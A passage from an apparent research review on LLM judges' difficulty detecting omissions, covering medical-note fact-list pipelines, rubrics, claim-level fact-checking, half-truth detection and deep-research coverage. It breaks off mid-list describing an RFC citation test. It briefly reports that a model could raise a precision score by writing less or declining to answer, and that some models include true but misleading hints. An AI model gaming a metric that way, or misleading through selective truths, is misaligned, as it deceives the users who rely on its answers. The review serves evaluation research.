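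The study also checked whether the judges objected to the right omission. When a judge and a clinician both considered an answer incomplete, they gave the same main reason only 24.6% of the time, and entirely different reasons 30.2% of the time. In one case, a clinician objected that advice on lifting weights during pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead cited missing warnings about when to stop exercising and about conditions such as preeclampsia. A detection rate based only on verdicts would count this as a correct detection.

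When the judges flagged an answer that clinicians considered complete, it was mostly because it lacked details that the clinicians thought unnecessary. When the judges passed an incomplete answer, they showed no sign of having noticed the clinician's concern in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the scoring method. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, sorted the reasons into these categories.

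The study didn't include wrong statements, so it can't confirm that judges are worse at catching omissions than at catching false claims. But its findings make it less likely that the poor results on omissions are specific to Composo's benchmark.

### Do people have the same blind spot?

Fu and colleagues argue that models fail at finding missing text for different reasons than people do, but they tested only models. The most relevant evidence about people is from Biro and colleagues (2025), who had physicians review AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. Some of the drafts contained planted errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study for clinicians, adds that most physicians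 didn't correct the drafts that contained errors.

Fox and colleagues cautiously conclude that the asymmetry seems specific to machine judges, not general to reviewing. On these figures, it arises partly because the machines are good at finding wrong statements. Without a source to check against, the physicians found about a third of the factual errors, while the best plain judge found half of the errors in MEDEC. The physicians caught omissions at a clearly higher rate than the best scored design did on planted omissions (8.3%), but at about the same rate as that design did on the commercial notes.

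The equal rates may reflect how carefully the physicians read more than how difficult each kind of error is to find, because a busy physician who skims a plausible draft and sends it will miss wrong statements and omissions alike. Other studies of human reviewers report detection rates from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and whether the reviewers had the source.

There are also reasons to expect people to find omissions harder to catch. Without a source, they too have to think of a missing item before they can ask about it. Even when they have the source, checking each of its statements against the note takes far more effort than checking whether the note makes sense.

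If the attention explanation is right, careful people with the transcript should find both kinds of error about equally often, while machines should not. Giving physicians the same transcripts and notes as the judges would test this, but Fox and colleagues' experiment had no human reviewers.

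## Which methods find omissions when the source is available?

A judge that has the transcript and is free to look for omissions still has to work out what to look for. The methods that find more omissions first list the facts in the transcript, then check the note for each one. This replaces one open question about what is missing with many small questions about whether a particular fact is present.

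### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind. On the note about the cough, it would work as follows:

1. A model reads the transcript without seeing the note and lists the clinically important facts, including the clear chest and the patient's remark that he feels hot all the time. The note's omissions can't influence the list, because the model never sees the note.
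2. A second model compares the list with the transcript and removes duplicates and unsupported facts.
3. It grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
4. A judge answers a closed question about each fact, called a presence check: does the note contain it fully, partly or not at all? The pipeline takes a second look at any fact the judge reports as absent.
5. The pipeline flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

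In one test, the first step produced about 39 facts per note and the second removed one or two of them.

MED-OMIT (2023), by Schumacher and colleagues, used lists of facts, weighted by importance, to measure omissions in medical summaries. Fox and colleagues later tested whether such lists help where plain judges fail, and how to turn the answers into a decision about the note.

The first version tested was a short one with only the list and the presence checks. On 131 pairs of notes, its paired discrimination on omissions was 0.786, compared with 0.570 for a plain judge that gave one score for faithfulness and completeness. The short version was also more stable, with three runs between 0.771 and 0.801.

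The second method uses the list-and-check prompt from the earlier prompt search, but gives the judge a high reasoning setting and up to 12,000 tokens to carry it out. With these settings, the judge gave nearly all sound notes exactly 10 out of 10, so Fox and colleagues could simply flag any note that scored below 10.

The table shows how the methods performed on single notes, 293 with an omission and 112 without. The plain judge in the table is the one with the detailed prompt and eight worked examples.

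| Method | Omissions caught | False alarms | Cost per note | What a flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, detailed prompt | 8.4% | 2.7% | \$0.005 | A score and comments |
| Full pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | \$0.45 | The missing fact, its grade and a transcript quote |
| One long reasoning call | 36.9% | 6.2% | \$0.046 | A score below 10 |

In the clinic where 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact, the pipeline would flag about 25 of those notes and 24 of the other 900. The reasoning call would flag 37 of the 100 and 56 of the other 900. It finds more omissions and costs a tenth as much, but a doctor would have to reread each flagged note against the transcript to find what is missing. The pipeline's flag might identify the missing fact, such as a clindamycin allergy, which a doctor can check in seconds.

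Both methods did better on critical facts, where the pipeline caught 39.7% of omissions and the reasoning call caught 58.9%. Neither method can easily be tuned to perform like the other. A stricter threshold for the reasoning call lowers its false alarm rate to 0.9%, but also lowers its detection rate to 14.3%.

These figures are uncertain. The pipeline's 2.7% is 3 of 112 sound notes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 7.6%. Fox and colleagues also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, but the pipeline's rule held up on the 162 omission pairs they hadn't used to choose it, catching 27.8% of them.

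It is also unclear how much of the reasoning call's success comes from listing facts. The plain completeness prompt, given the same reasoning budget, reached almost the same paired discrimination (0.670 against 0.669), but nobody tested whether it would also give sound notes a perfect score. When Fox and colleagues switched to a Gemini model, the plain judge caught 16.5% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms. The pipeline caught 22.1% at the same false-alarm rate, a gain of only 5.6 points, so better judges may need this help less.

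### Why an average hides an omission

Coverage, the share of facts on the list that the note contains, is a poor basis for a flag. With 38 facts on the list, one missing fact lowers coverage by 2.6 percentage points, however important the fact is.

Suppose one note leaves out only a penicillin allergy, and another includes the allergy but leaves out two harmless details about the patient's job. The first note has coverage of 37/38 (97.4%) and the second 36/38 (94.7%). Any coverage threshold that flags the first note for its dangerous omission also flags the second, whose omissions are harmless.

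The real scores were just as close together. Sound notes averaged 95.3% coverage, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission. On the 131 flawed notes in the smaller test, a coverage threshold caught 7.6% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same answers from the same judge.

Flagging a note for *any* missing fact doesn't work either, because small error rates add up. If a judge wrongly reports a fact as absent with probability $e$, and its errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm among $n$ facts is

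$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

If each check independently has a probability $e = 0.01$ of wrongly marking a fact as missing, the chance of flagging a complete note is 32% with 38 facts but only 6% with six critical ones. Writers of sound notes also leave out minor facts on purpose. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes for missing supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0% and false alarms rose to 35.7%. A deliberately naive method modelled on RAGAS, an open-source evaluation library, listed about 62 facts per consultation without grading them by importance and flagged 98.7% of the sound notes.

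The pipeline therefore depends heavily on its grades, which are debatable. A physician co-author reviewed ten facts that had triggered flags and considered all ten clinically important, but graded only one as critical in a blind review and six in a second, unblinded review. The step that checks and grades the list accounts for 71% of the 45-cent cost.

### How much of the gain comes from the list?

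The pipeline gives the judge a list and asks it a separate question about each item. To measure the effect of the list alone, Fox and colleagues added the pipeline's list to the plain judge's prompt but still asked for a single score. Paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. The short pipeline, with a similar list and closed questions, reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the total gain, and the closed questions account for the rest.

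That split is rough, because the judge with the list ran only once. The plain judge's three runs ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. The list would account for 45% of the gain if measured from the lowest run and 17% if measured from the highest. Either way, most of the gain seems to come from the closed questions. Even with the list, the judge used only four different scores for 198 notes, so its scores were too coarse to reliably reflect one missing fact.

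Reasoning narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With both the list and a high reasoning setting, the plain judge scored 0.699 and cost about three times as much as the pipeline's checking step.

Splitting the judgement into general criteria didn't help. G-Eval, a widely used method that scores several named qualities separately, reached only 0.568 on omissions in the larger test. A judge with a checklist of about 25 items drawn from the transcript reached 0.647, and the naive method with 62 facts reached 0.817. More facts don't always help, though. On the smaller set of notes, the 62-fact list reached 0.801, about the same as the 0.786 for the pipeline's 39 facts.

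Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit from separate questions when models had to pick out the words that satisfy a rule. Qwen2.5-14B scored an F1 of 0.396 when it wrote out the matching words, 0.528 when it filled in a yes or no for each word on one form, and 0.761 when it judged each word in a separate query.

### Does the benchmark favour the method?

One objection to these results is that the pipeline may do well because it looks for exactly the sort of fact that Fox and colleagues deleted. They made their flawed notes by deleting facts from lists that a model had extracted from the transcripts. The pipeline extracts its own list in much the same way, with the same model.

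They reply that the naive method matched the pipeline's paired discrimination even though it used different prompts and had a different model extract the facts. They add that the extraction method had also recovered nearly all the facts that people wrote down before the pipeline existed. DeLucia and colleagues independently found that plain judges do badly on completeness, although that confirms the problem without supporting this solution.

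They also gave the physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed, without revealing which judgment came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. In six of them, the pipeline had named the deleted fact, which the other judge had clearly missed. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only ten notes, they were selected, and the physician had helped to design the study.

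The naive method's result is the best of these replies because it rules out shared prompts and a shared extraction model as the main explanation. But the naive method also starts from a list extracted by a model. If models tend to overlook some kinds of fact, those facts would be missing from both the benchmark and every such method's list, and the test couldn't reveal the gap.

Real notes provide a partial check, because nobody planted their omissions. Of the 87 commercial notes with a confirmed omission, the pipeline flagged 45, and 34 of those flags named the same fact the audit had confirmed. Fox and colleagues matched the facts by their wording, so the figure of 34 is approximate.

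### Where the fact-list methods fail

Neither method could detect an omission when the fact missing from one place in the note was restated in another. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes. The reasoning call flagged four, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate. It caught 53.3% of the omissions that left no trace of the fact anywhere in the note.

A presence check is correct here because the fact is in the note, though usually under another heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section for the facts that belong in it, but they haven't tested this.

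The pipeline is also bad at catching wrong statements (commissions). Its paired discrimination on them was 0.661, compared with 0.939 for the best plain judge and 0.978 for the reasoning call. An invented diagnosis doesn't remove any fact from the note, so coverage stays the same. Anyone who uses the pipeline needs a second judge to check that the transcript supports what the note says.

The flagging rules didn't transfer to commercial notes, which is the biggest practical problem. The table shows the results on the same notes Fox and colleagues used to test their best plain judge.

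| Method | Confirmed omissions flagged | Cleared notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best plain judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Full pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| One long reasoning call | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| One long reasoning call, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |

The pipeline found an average of 2.0 missing facts per commercial note, compared with 1.1 per note in the benchmark. Even if some of the flags on cleared notes are correct, a clinic would have to handle many more flags than expected from the benchmark.

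With a threshold reset for these notes, the reasoning call caught about as many omissions as the plain judge and raised about half as many false alarms. That is useful but far less impressive than the benchmark results. A clinic would need a set of its own notes, already checked for omissions, to find a suitable threshold. Nobody has reset the pipeline's grades in the same way.

### When a simpler judge does as well

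Two other studies seem to contradict the case for splitting up the task. The first, *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025), compared three ways of finding which information from a set of background texts is missing from an answer.

The most elaborate method splits the answer and the texts into single statements and asks a model which statements follow from which. With $r$ statements in the answer and $c$ relevant ones in the texts, it requires $2rc + c(c-1)$ comparisons, or 2,926 for an answer with 20 statements and texts with 38 relevant ones. The second method turns the material into questions, answers them from each text and from the answer under review, and compares the results. The third gives one model everything and asks which facts the answer covers and which it misses.

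The simple method did best on average. When each method used its best model, the simple method's scores agreed with the known labels 85% of the time, compared with 81% for the question method. The most elaborate method did worse than both, probably because it compares statements without their context. However, the simple method's results depended more on the choice of model, and irrelevant material in longer texts sometimes caused it to make mistakes. On the dataset with longer texts, the question method was significantly better for three of the five models.

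Even the simple method requires a list of covered and missing facts, so it resembles the long reasoning call more than a plain judge that returns one score. The study mainly shows that a single call can sometimes both list the facts and check them.

The omissions were also easier to find. The background texts contradicted each other on the point the question asked about, and an incomplete answer gave only one side. Dejl and colleagues had shortened the texts to the material relevant to the question. A judge of medical notes has to find one missing fact among dozens, without a question to narrow the search.

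The second study, *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), compares a holistic judge, which applies general criteria such as correctness and completeness to the whole answer, with atomic judges, which first split a text into single claims. All the judges receive a question, a reference and an answer.

The table shows how often they recognised incomplete answers to 200 questions from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts. Each incomplete answer contained about half of these parts.

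| What the judge splits into claims | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (holistic judge) | 70% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| The answer | 55.5% | 16% | 12.5% |
| The reference | 95% | 87% | 74.5% |
| Both | 80% | 61% | 52% |

Splitting the answer into claims made judges worse at noticing omissions. This makes sense because a judge that checks every claim in an incomplete answer will find them all true. Splitting the reference, like the pipeline, gives the judge a list of what the answer should contain. It used only 28% to 29% more tokens than the holistic judge. Splitting both worked less well than splitting the reference alone.

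The holistic judge was good enough when omissions were obvious. QAMPARI questions ask for a list of at least five answers, and the incomplete responses gave only half the list. The holistic judge got more than 99% of its verdicts right on these questions, so a method that uses more compute could improve accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Zhang's results also show a problem with counting every item on the list equally. In a sample of 60 answers, Zhang considered nine of the "incomplete" ASQA answers acceptable. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. By this looser standard, the judge that split the reference did worst. Among answers written by language models, it accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers as complete, though some of these probably did lack something from the reference.

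This study supports using presence checks to find what is missing, but not to decide whether the omission matters. Its references were also short and came with the task, whereas a pipeline for medical notes has to extract its list from a conversation.

Finding omissions may not require a list. Oukelmoun and colleagues represent French medical texts as embeddings, which are sequences of numbers that roughly capture what words mean, and use anomaly detection to find omissions in summaries. They report satisfactory results from a small language-processing model that needs little computing power, which could suit a hospital that can't spend 45 cents on every note.

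### Who writes the list?

Models are worse at writing lists than at judging single items, so a fact list is likely to leave out some necessary facts and include some unnecessary ones. The judge won't look for the missing facts, and it will flag good notes for omitting the unnecessary ones.

In another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, models received a list of whole numbers and a rule such as "divisible by 3". Qwen2.5-72B made no mistakes when it judged the numbers one by one, but its F1 was only 0.787 when it had to list all the numbers that satisfied the rule. It could evidently apply the rule, so most of the difficulty must lie in producing the whole list in one pass.

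Asking for a rule instead of a list almost eliminated the problem. In the word task, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.259 when it listed the matching words itself and 0.999 when it wrote a short program to test each word, which a computer then ran on the list.

Reasoning helped almost as much, raising GPT-5.1's score for listing words from 0.673 to 0.976 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.881 to 0.964. The extra text presumably let both models go through the words one at a time.

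Rules such as "include every medicine the patient takes" could cover some requirements for a medical note, but no simple rule identifies every fact that could change a patient's care. Chen and colleagues studied a task with no ready-made rule, in which models wrote tests for computer programs from a description of what the programs should do. Reasoning raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.650 to 0.864 but did not improve GPT-5.1's. The tests written by open models failed mostly because they demanded behaviour that the description never mentioned. A fact list with the same fault would cause false alarms.

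Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't reliably find omissions. When Chen and colleagues combined ten attempts, the pooled lists still contained at most 55% of the right answers on average. Having the model filter its own suggestions didn't consistently produce a better list than a single attempt.

Extracting facts from a transcript should be easier, because the model can see them all. It worked well on consultations that Fox and colleagues had written themselves, but real recordings were harder. With their first prompt, 33.3% of the fact lists for one collection still had serious problems after a revision. The model had turned garbled speech into definite facts and padded the lists with small talk. Improvements to the method eventually reduced the share to 7.0%.

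Many tasks have no transcript to extract facts from. A judge can then use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and models increasingly write these too. But a rubric can be incomplete. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example of one that lacks an essential criterion and so lets a factual error through.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written by people and by models on 1,147 pairs of answers. It reports a 27% gap in accuracy in favour of the human rubrics, which extra computation didn't close. Models checked explicit instructions well but often failed to identify unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly visitors. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer looks better.

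A poor rubric can be worse than no rubric at all. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%.

These accuracy figures don't show how much of the problem comes from missing criteria and how much from bad ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) proposes measuring the two separately, using the share of reference criteria that the generated rubric fails to cover and the share of generated criteria that match nothing in the reference. The first measure depends on the quality of the reference rubric, which may also have gaps.

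*Rubricon* (2026) describes a way to make rubrics more complete. A model writes an answer designed to satisfy the current rubric, and a reviewer lists what that answer still lacks. Another model turns the valid complaints into new criteria and discards those that matter only for one way of answering. This can expose gaps in the rubric, but it depends on the reviewer noticing what is missing from an answer, which is the task that judges find hard.

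*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes building rubrics for research questions by pooling material from several reports on the same question. If one report leaves out an important point, another may include it. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their comparisons with other rubrics, while model-written ones won 40% and human-written ones 28%. These comparisons measured preference, not completeness, and pooling can't recover a point that all the reports leave out.

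## Can fact-checking with retrieval find what an answer left out?

Many answers aren't based on a transcript. If someone asks a chatbot what to know before taking sildenafil (Viagra), a judge that needs evidence has to search for it, usually with a search engine or in a collection such as Wikipedia. This is called retrieval, and automatic fact-checkers have used it for years. Most of them search only for evidence about the claims an answer makes, so they don't look for important information it left out.

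### Checking an answer claim by claim

In the standard procedure, a model splits the answer into short claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. The checker then searches for evidence on each claim and marks the claim as supported or not.

Suppose the answer says that sildenafil can cause headaches. The checker searches for this, finds a page of drug information and marks the claim as supported. The same page may warn that sildenafil can cause a fatal drop in blood pressure in people who take nitrates, a type of heart medicine. If the answer doesn't mention nitrates, the checker has no claim about them to search for. Even if the retrieved text includes the warning, the checker only has to decide whether the page supports the claim about headaches.

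Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this procedure into a widely used score, the share of an answer's claims that a chosen knowledge source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{supported claims in } y}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

FActScore asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check the claims against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in a biography by InstructGPT, 58.3% in one by ChatGPT, and 71.5% in one by PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

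The score measures precision, or how much of what the answer says is right, but not recall, or how much of what it should say is there. Min and colleagues point out that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or declining to answer. They also found more errors towards the end of the biographies, so a model could probably raise its score by stopping early. The score also counts every claim equally, as does the open-source version in *OpenFActScore* (2025).

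Splitting an answer into claims can also create omissions. In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE, a popular checker, had extracted from chatbot answers. They judged 12.68% of the claims incomplete, and about half of these had lost a condition. One answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim kept only the fall in price. Without the condition, the checker may mark a sound statement as wrong.

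### Counting facts to measure recall

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims with Google Search. They paired it with a score called F1@K that also rewards answers for containing enough facts. Dejl and colleagues give its measure of recall as

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of supported facts in the answer and $K$ is the number wanted. F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and precision $P$:

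$$F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

This stops a model from getting a high score with one safe sentence, but it ignores which facts the answer contains. Suppose one answer about sildenafil has 20 true facts but no warning about nitrates, while another has 15 true facts, including the warning. Both have a precision of 1. If $K$ is 20, the first answer has a recall of 1 and an F1@20 of 1. The second has a recall of 0.75 and an F1@20 of 0.86, so the more dangerous answer scores higher. Changing $K$ can't reverse the order, because the answers tie when $K$ is 15 or below and the first scores higher at any larger $K$.

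It's also unclear how to choose $K$. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports that Wei and colleagues used the median number of claims produced by a group of models, so the standard depends on what models already write. Liu and colleagues add that using a single $K$ for all questions overestimates coverage on simple ones and underestimates it on complex ones. Even when a low score is justified, it doesn't identify which fact to add.

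### Searching from the question

A checker can instead search for the user's question before looking at the answer, and use the results to list what a good answer needs. Jafari and colleagues built a system that does this. It retrieves documents for the question, has a model extract short facts from them, and merges duplicates. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic, then checks whether the answer covers each fact on the ranked list. The method is the same as the fact lists for medical notes, except that the facts come from search results instead of a transcript.

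For sildenafil, suppose the system lists ten facts. The nitrate warning gets 5 on both ratings, and the other nine facts get 3. The system rescales each rating to between 0 and 1, so if the two ratings are weighted equally, the warning counts twice as much as any other fact. The answer without the warning covers all nine of the other facts, while the answer with it covers six of those nine. Anything else in the answers doesn't count towards recall.

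| Measure | 20 facts, no warning | 15 facts, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1@20 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Recall of the ten listed facts | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| The same, weighted by importance | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Recall of the most important fact | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The list includes the warning, but the answer that omits it still has the higher recall, even with weighting. As with coverage of medical notes, the dangerous omission is hard to see in the average. Only the last measure, which uses just the top of the list, ranks the safer answer first.

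Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions. On LongFact, which asks for long factual answers on 38 topics, the models covered 30% to 44% of the listed facts. They covered only 3% to 11% of the facts on biographies and 4% to 9% on LongForm, a more varied set of writing tasks. The models covered the most important facts more reliably than the full lists.

These low figures probably exaggerate how much the answers left out. The extraction prompt instructs the model to list specific and unusual facts and avoid general statements, so a biography could cover the main events of someone's life and still miss most of the list. Precision was also suspiciously low. GPT-4o-mini scored 13.3% on biographies of 183 people, while the older ChatGPT had scored 58.3% on the same people in Min and colleagues' test. Most of the unsupported claims didn't contradict the evidence, so many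 may have been true statements that the retrieved pages didn't mention. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision than recall, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

Liu and colleagues built their lists from answers instead. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 questions. For the 447 taken from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, the facts come from popular human answers. For the other 649, they pooled the facts that four leading models gave and kept those that a web search supported. The models with the highest precision weren't always those with the highest recall, so a claim-by-claim score can't replace a measure of completeness. As with pooled rubrics, though, a list pooled from four models can't include a warning that all four left out.

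Dejl and colleagues compared answers to 500 Reddit questions with pages retrieved for each question. This method avoids that gap but depends on the search finding the right pages.

### How much do long research reports cover?

Omissions are a concern for "deep research" agents, which search the web many times and write a long report. Their users often can't tell what is missing, because they asked for the report to learn about the subject.

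In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured coverage with checklists drawn from Wikipedia. They started from 48 articles and followed links up to three steps away, keeping the links that a model considered useful for research. The links from each article form a tree, and each of the 144 test cases covers ten branches of one tree. A model wrote a broad research question for each case, which was all the agents saw. The model also turned every link in the case into a check of whether an agent's report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. That makes 44,102 checks, or about 306 per report.

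Each report gets a breadth score, which weights the ten branches equally, and a depth score, which rewards following a chain of related facts. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the two, so covering one part of the subject thoroughly can't make up for ignoring most of it. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 16 agents at 57.04%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 50.98%. The lowest score was 32%.

Readers may not have needed everything in the 43% that the best reports missed. A sensible writer wouldn't include all 306 relationships, and the agents had no way to know which ones would count. Scores may also depend on the checklist's source, which was Wikipedia. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search but 47.9% in a standard framework that searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The framework also changed how the agent worked, so searching Wikipedia may not explain the whole gain.

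The checks in *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are closer to what a professional reader would want. The team analysed 3,079 Chinese financial reports by professional analysts to find questions that kept coming up in reports of the same type. For instance, analysts writing about oil and gas producers often ask what gives the company an advantage over its rivals and whether that advantage can last. The analysis produced 921 questions with 8,160 yes-or-no checks across 99 types of report.

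A typical expert report covered only 54% of the questions for its type. Three reports together covered 79%, and ten covered 96%. This is more evidence that a single reference, even a professional one, is a poor standard for completeness. When Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that one source report supported, the agents' scores rose by an average of 10.5 points because many of their omissions no longer counted.

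They also tested whether omissions change their scores. When they deleted every passage answering one question, the average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Adding 40% irrelevant text had no detectable effect, although the test could have missed a gain of up to about 3 points. The judges responded far more strongly to these deletions than plain judges do to a missing fact in a medical note, but the task was easier because a whole analysis was missing and the checklist named it. Still, the first judge's score fell for only 20 of the 27 deleted analyses and the second's for 22.

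The best of ten agents, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59.5 out of 100 with one judge and 50.6 with the other. Completeness here means only that the analysis is present, so a report with wrong figures could still score well. Wang and colleagues tried to measure faulty reasoning separately, but their two judges rarely agreed on it.

### When every statement is true

A text can also mislead by what it selects. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's e-census. The claim left out that the government would supply them. A half-truth like this is accurate but omits something that would change what readers conclude. Cherry-picking similarly misleads by choosing facts that favour one side.

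Sometimes a text contains a clue that something is missing. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) quotes a German newspaper's report that only half of those surveyed considered a public broadcaster balanced, while 22% thought it leaned left, which leaves about 28% unaccounted for. A careful reader could notice the gap but would need the survey to find out what those people said.

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) tested whether fact-checkers catch half-truths. It used about 15,000 claims from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that rates a claim as true only if it is accurate and complete. The checkers received the evidence from PolitiFact's article on each claim, without the final ruling, and labeled the claim true, half-true or false.

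Tang and colleagues also built an add-on called TRACER. One of the test claims was "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills had indeed risen, and a checker called HiSS labelled the claim true. TRACER reassessed it in four steps:

1. It separated evidence that the claim already reflects from evidence that the claim leaves out.
2. It inferred the message that the claim was meant to convey, that Obama's economic policies were to blame.
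3. It worked out what else would have to be true for that message to hold, and looked for omitted evidence that bears on it. The article said that electricity rates had risen faster under Bush.
4. Since this undermined the message, it changed the label to half-true.

The table shows results on 2,000 newer claims, of which 406 were half-truths.

| Checker | Half-truths found | "Half-true" verdicts that were correct |
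|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | 6.9% | 18.2% |
| HiSS | 37.9% | 53.7% |
| HiSS with TRACER | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with TRACER | 79.3% | 48.5% |

Breaking a claim into smaller parts may help explain why ProgramFC and HiSS missed so many half-truths, but QACheck also does this and found 54.4% of them, and the checkers didn't all use the same language model. TRACER's gains are easier to interpret because the underlying checker stays the same. With TRACER, the checker found many more half-truths without raising the share of false alarms, though about half of its "half-true" verdicts were still wrong.

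This experiment doesn't test the hardest part of the job, which is finding the missing context. PolitiFact's journalists had already put it in their articles, so the checkers only had to recognise that it mattered. A system that searches only for utility prices under Obama might never find the figures for Bush. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims and concluded that models need selected evidence even when they can reason and search the web.

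Having the right evidence isn't always enough either. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four recent models on 150 claims labelled as cherry-picked or as having conflicting evidence. The models were given evidence that people had selected, with material on both sides. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The prompt told them not to choose a side when the evidence conflicted, and gave three worked examples. They still chose a side for 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. With a neutral prompt, they did so for 59% to 64%.

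Better searching can't fix this, because the models already had the evidence they needed. Two of them often recognised the conflict when asked about it separately. GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Xu had turned the models' reasoning off or down to a minimum, so they might do better with more reasoning.

Some of the supposed errors are also debatable. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. An earlier panel of models answered "refuted", which many readers would accept. Xu acknowledges that nobody has independently confirmed the benchmark's "conflicting" labels.

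A judge may also pass a misleading text because it checks only whether the main point survived. *FACTWASH* (2026) examines AI systems that save notes for later use and sometimes turn hearsay into fact by dropping words such as "rumour has it". When asked whether each note would mislead a later reader, a judge missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged. It explained that the notes preserved the core fact, but they had lost the words that showed how far to trust that fact.

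For news, the system in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) retrieves other reports on the same events from around the same time and has a model write down facts in them that the article under review omits. This gives the judge a specific omission to consider, though the judge still has to decide whether it matters.

### What a search can't supply

A checker can miss an omission because its search fails to return the missing fact. *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025) describes a system that checked political claims against voting records and international statistics. Excluding the cases where the system found no relevant evidence raised its accuracy by 13.1 points for claims about votes and 21.5 points for claims about the statistics.

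Search failures are harder to notice when the aim is to measure recall. If a good answer needs ten facts and the search finds only six, an answer with just those six gets a perfect score. This may be common when the system that wrote the answer used the same search engine as the checker, because both tend to miss the same pages.

Models don't always report a lack of evidence, as a careful checker would. Xu's test included 35 claims for which the evidence was insufficient, and the four models still labeled between 8.6% and 28.6% of them as supported or refuted.

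Retrieved pages can also be wrong or selective. Dejl and colleagues warn that a checker that treats everything in them as required will penalise a good answer for leaving out misinformation. Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) found in *TruthTrap* that answer-writing models often include true but misleading hints in their final answers. If the checker builds its list of required points from similar material, it may count a misleadingly selective answer as complete.

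Retrieval can't find facts that nobody has written down. A search won't turn up a side effect that doctors have noticed but nobody has reported, and comparing news reports can't reveal something that every reporter left out.

Other facts are private. A web search can show that sildenafil is dangerous with nitrates, but not that this user takes nitroglycerin for angina. The judge needs the user's medication list to check that.

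## What if the record given to the judge is itself incomplete?

A medication list can have gaps too. If another clinic prescribed the nitroglycerin, the user's own doctor may never have added it to the list, which would then look the same as one for someone who doesn't take the drug. A judge that relies on the list will pass an answer that leaves out the warning about nitrates.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested how judges treat an incomplete record when other evidence they see contradicts it. They used amendment records, which list documents that newer ones have replaced. A company might give one to a judge that checks whether an answer cites a contract, regulation or technical standard still in force. These records often lag behind the latest changes.

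### A record with half its entries missing

The documents in the test were RFCs, the numbered texts in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards. The publisher's index records which RFC replaced which, so nobody had to label the answers by hand. Shah and colleagues picked 48 cases in which one newer RFC had replaced an older one. Each question asked which document specified a topic on a given date, and each answer cited one RFC. For each case they wrote four items:

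- a *fault*, which cites the old RFC after its replacement came out
- a *control*, which correctly cites the new RFC
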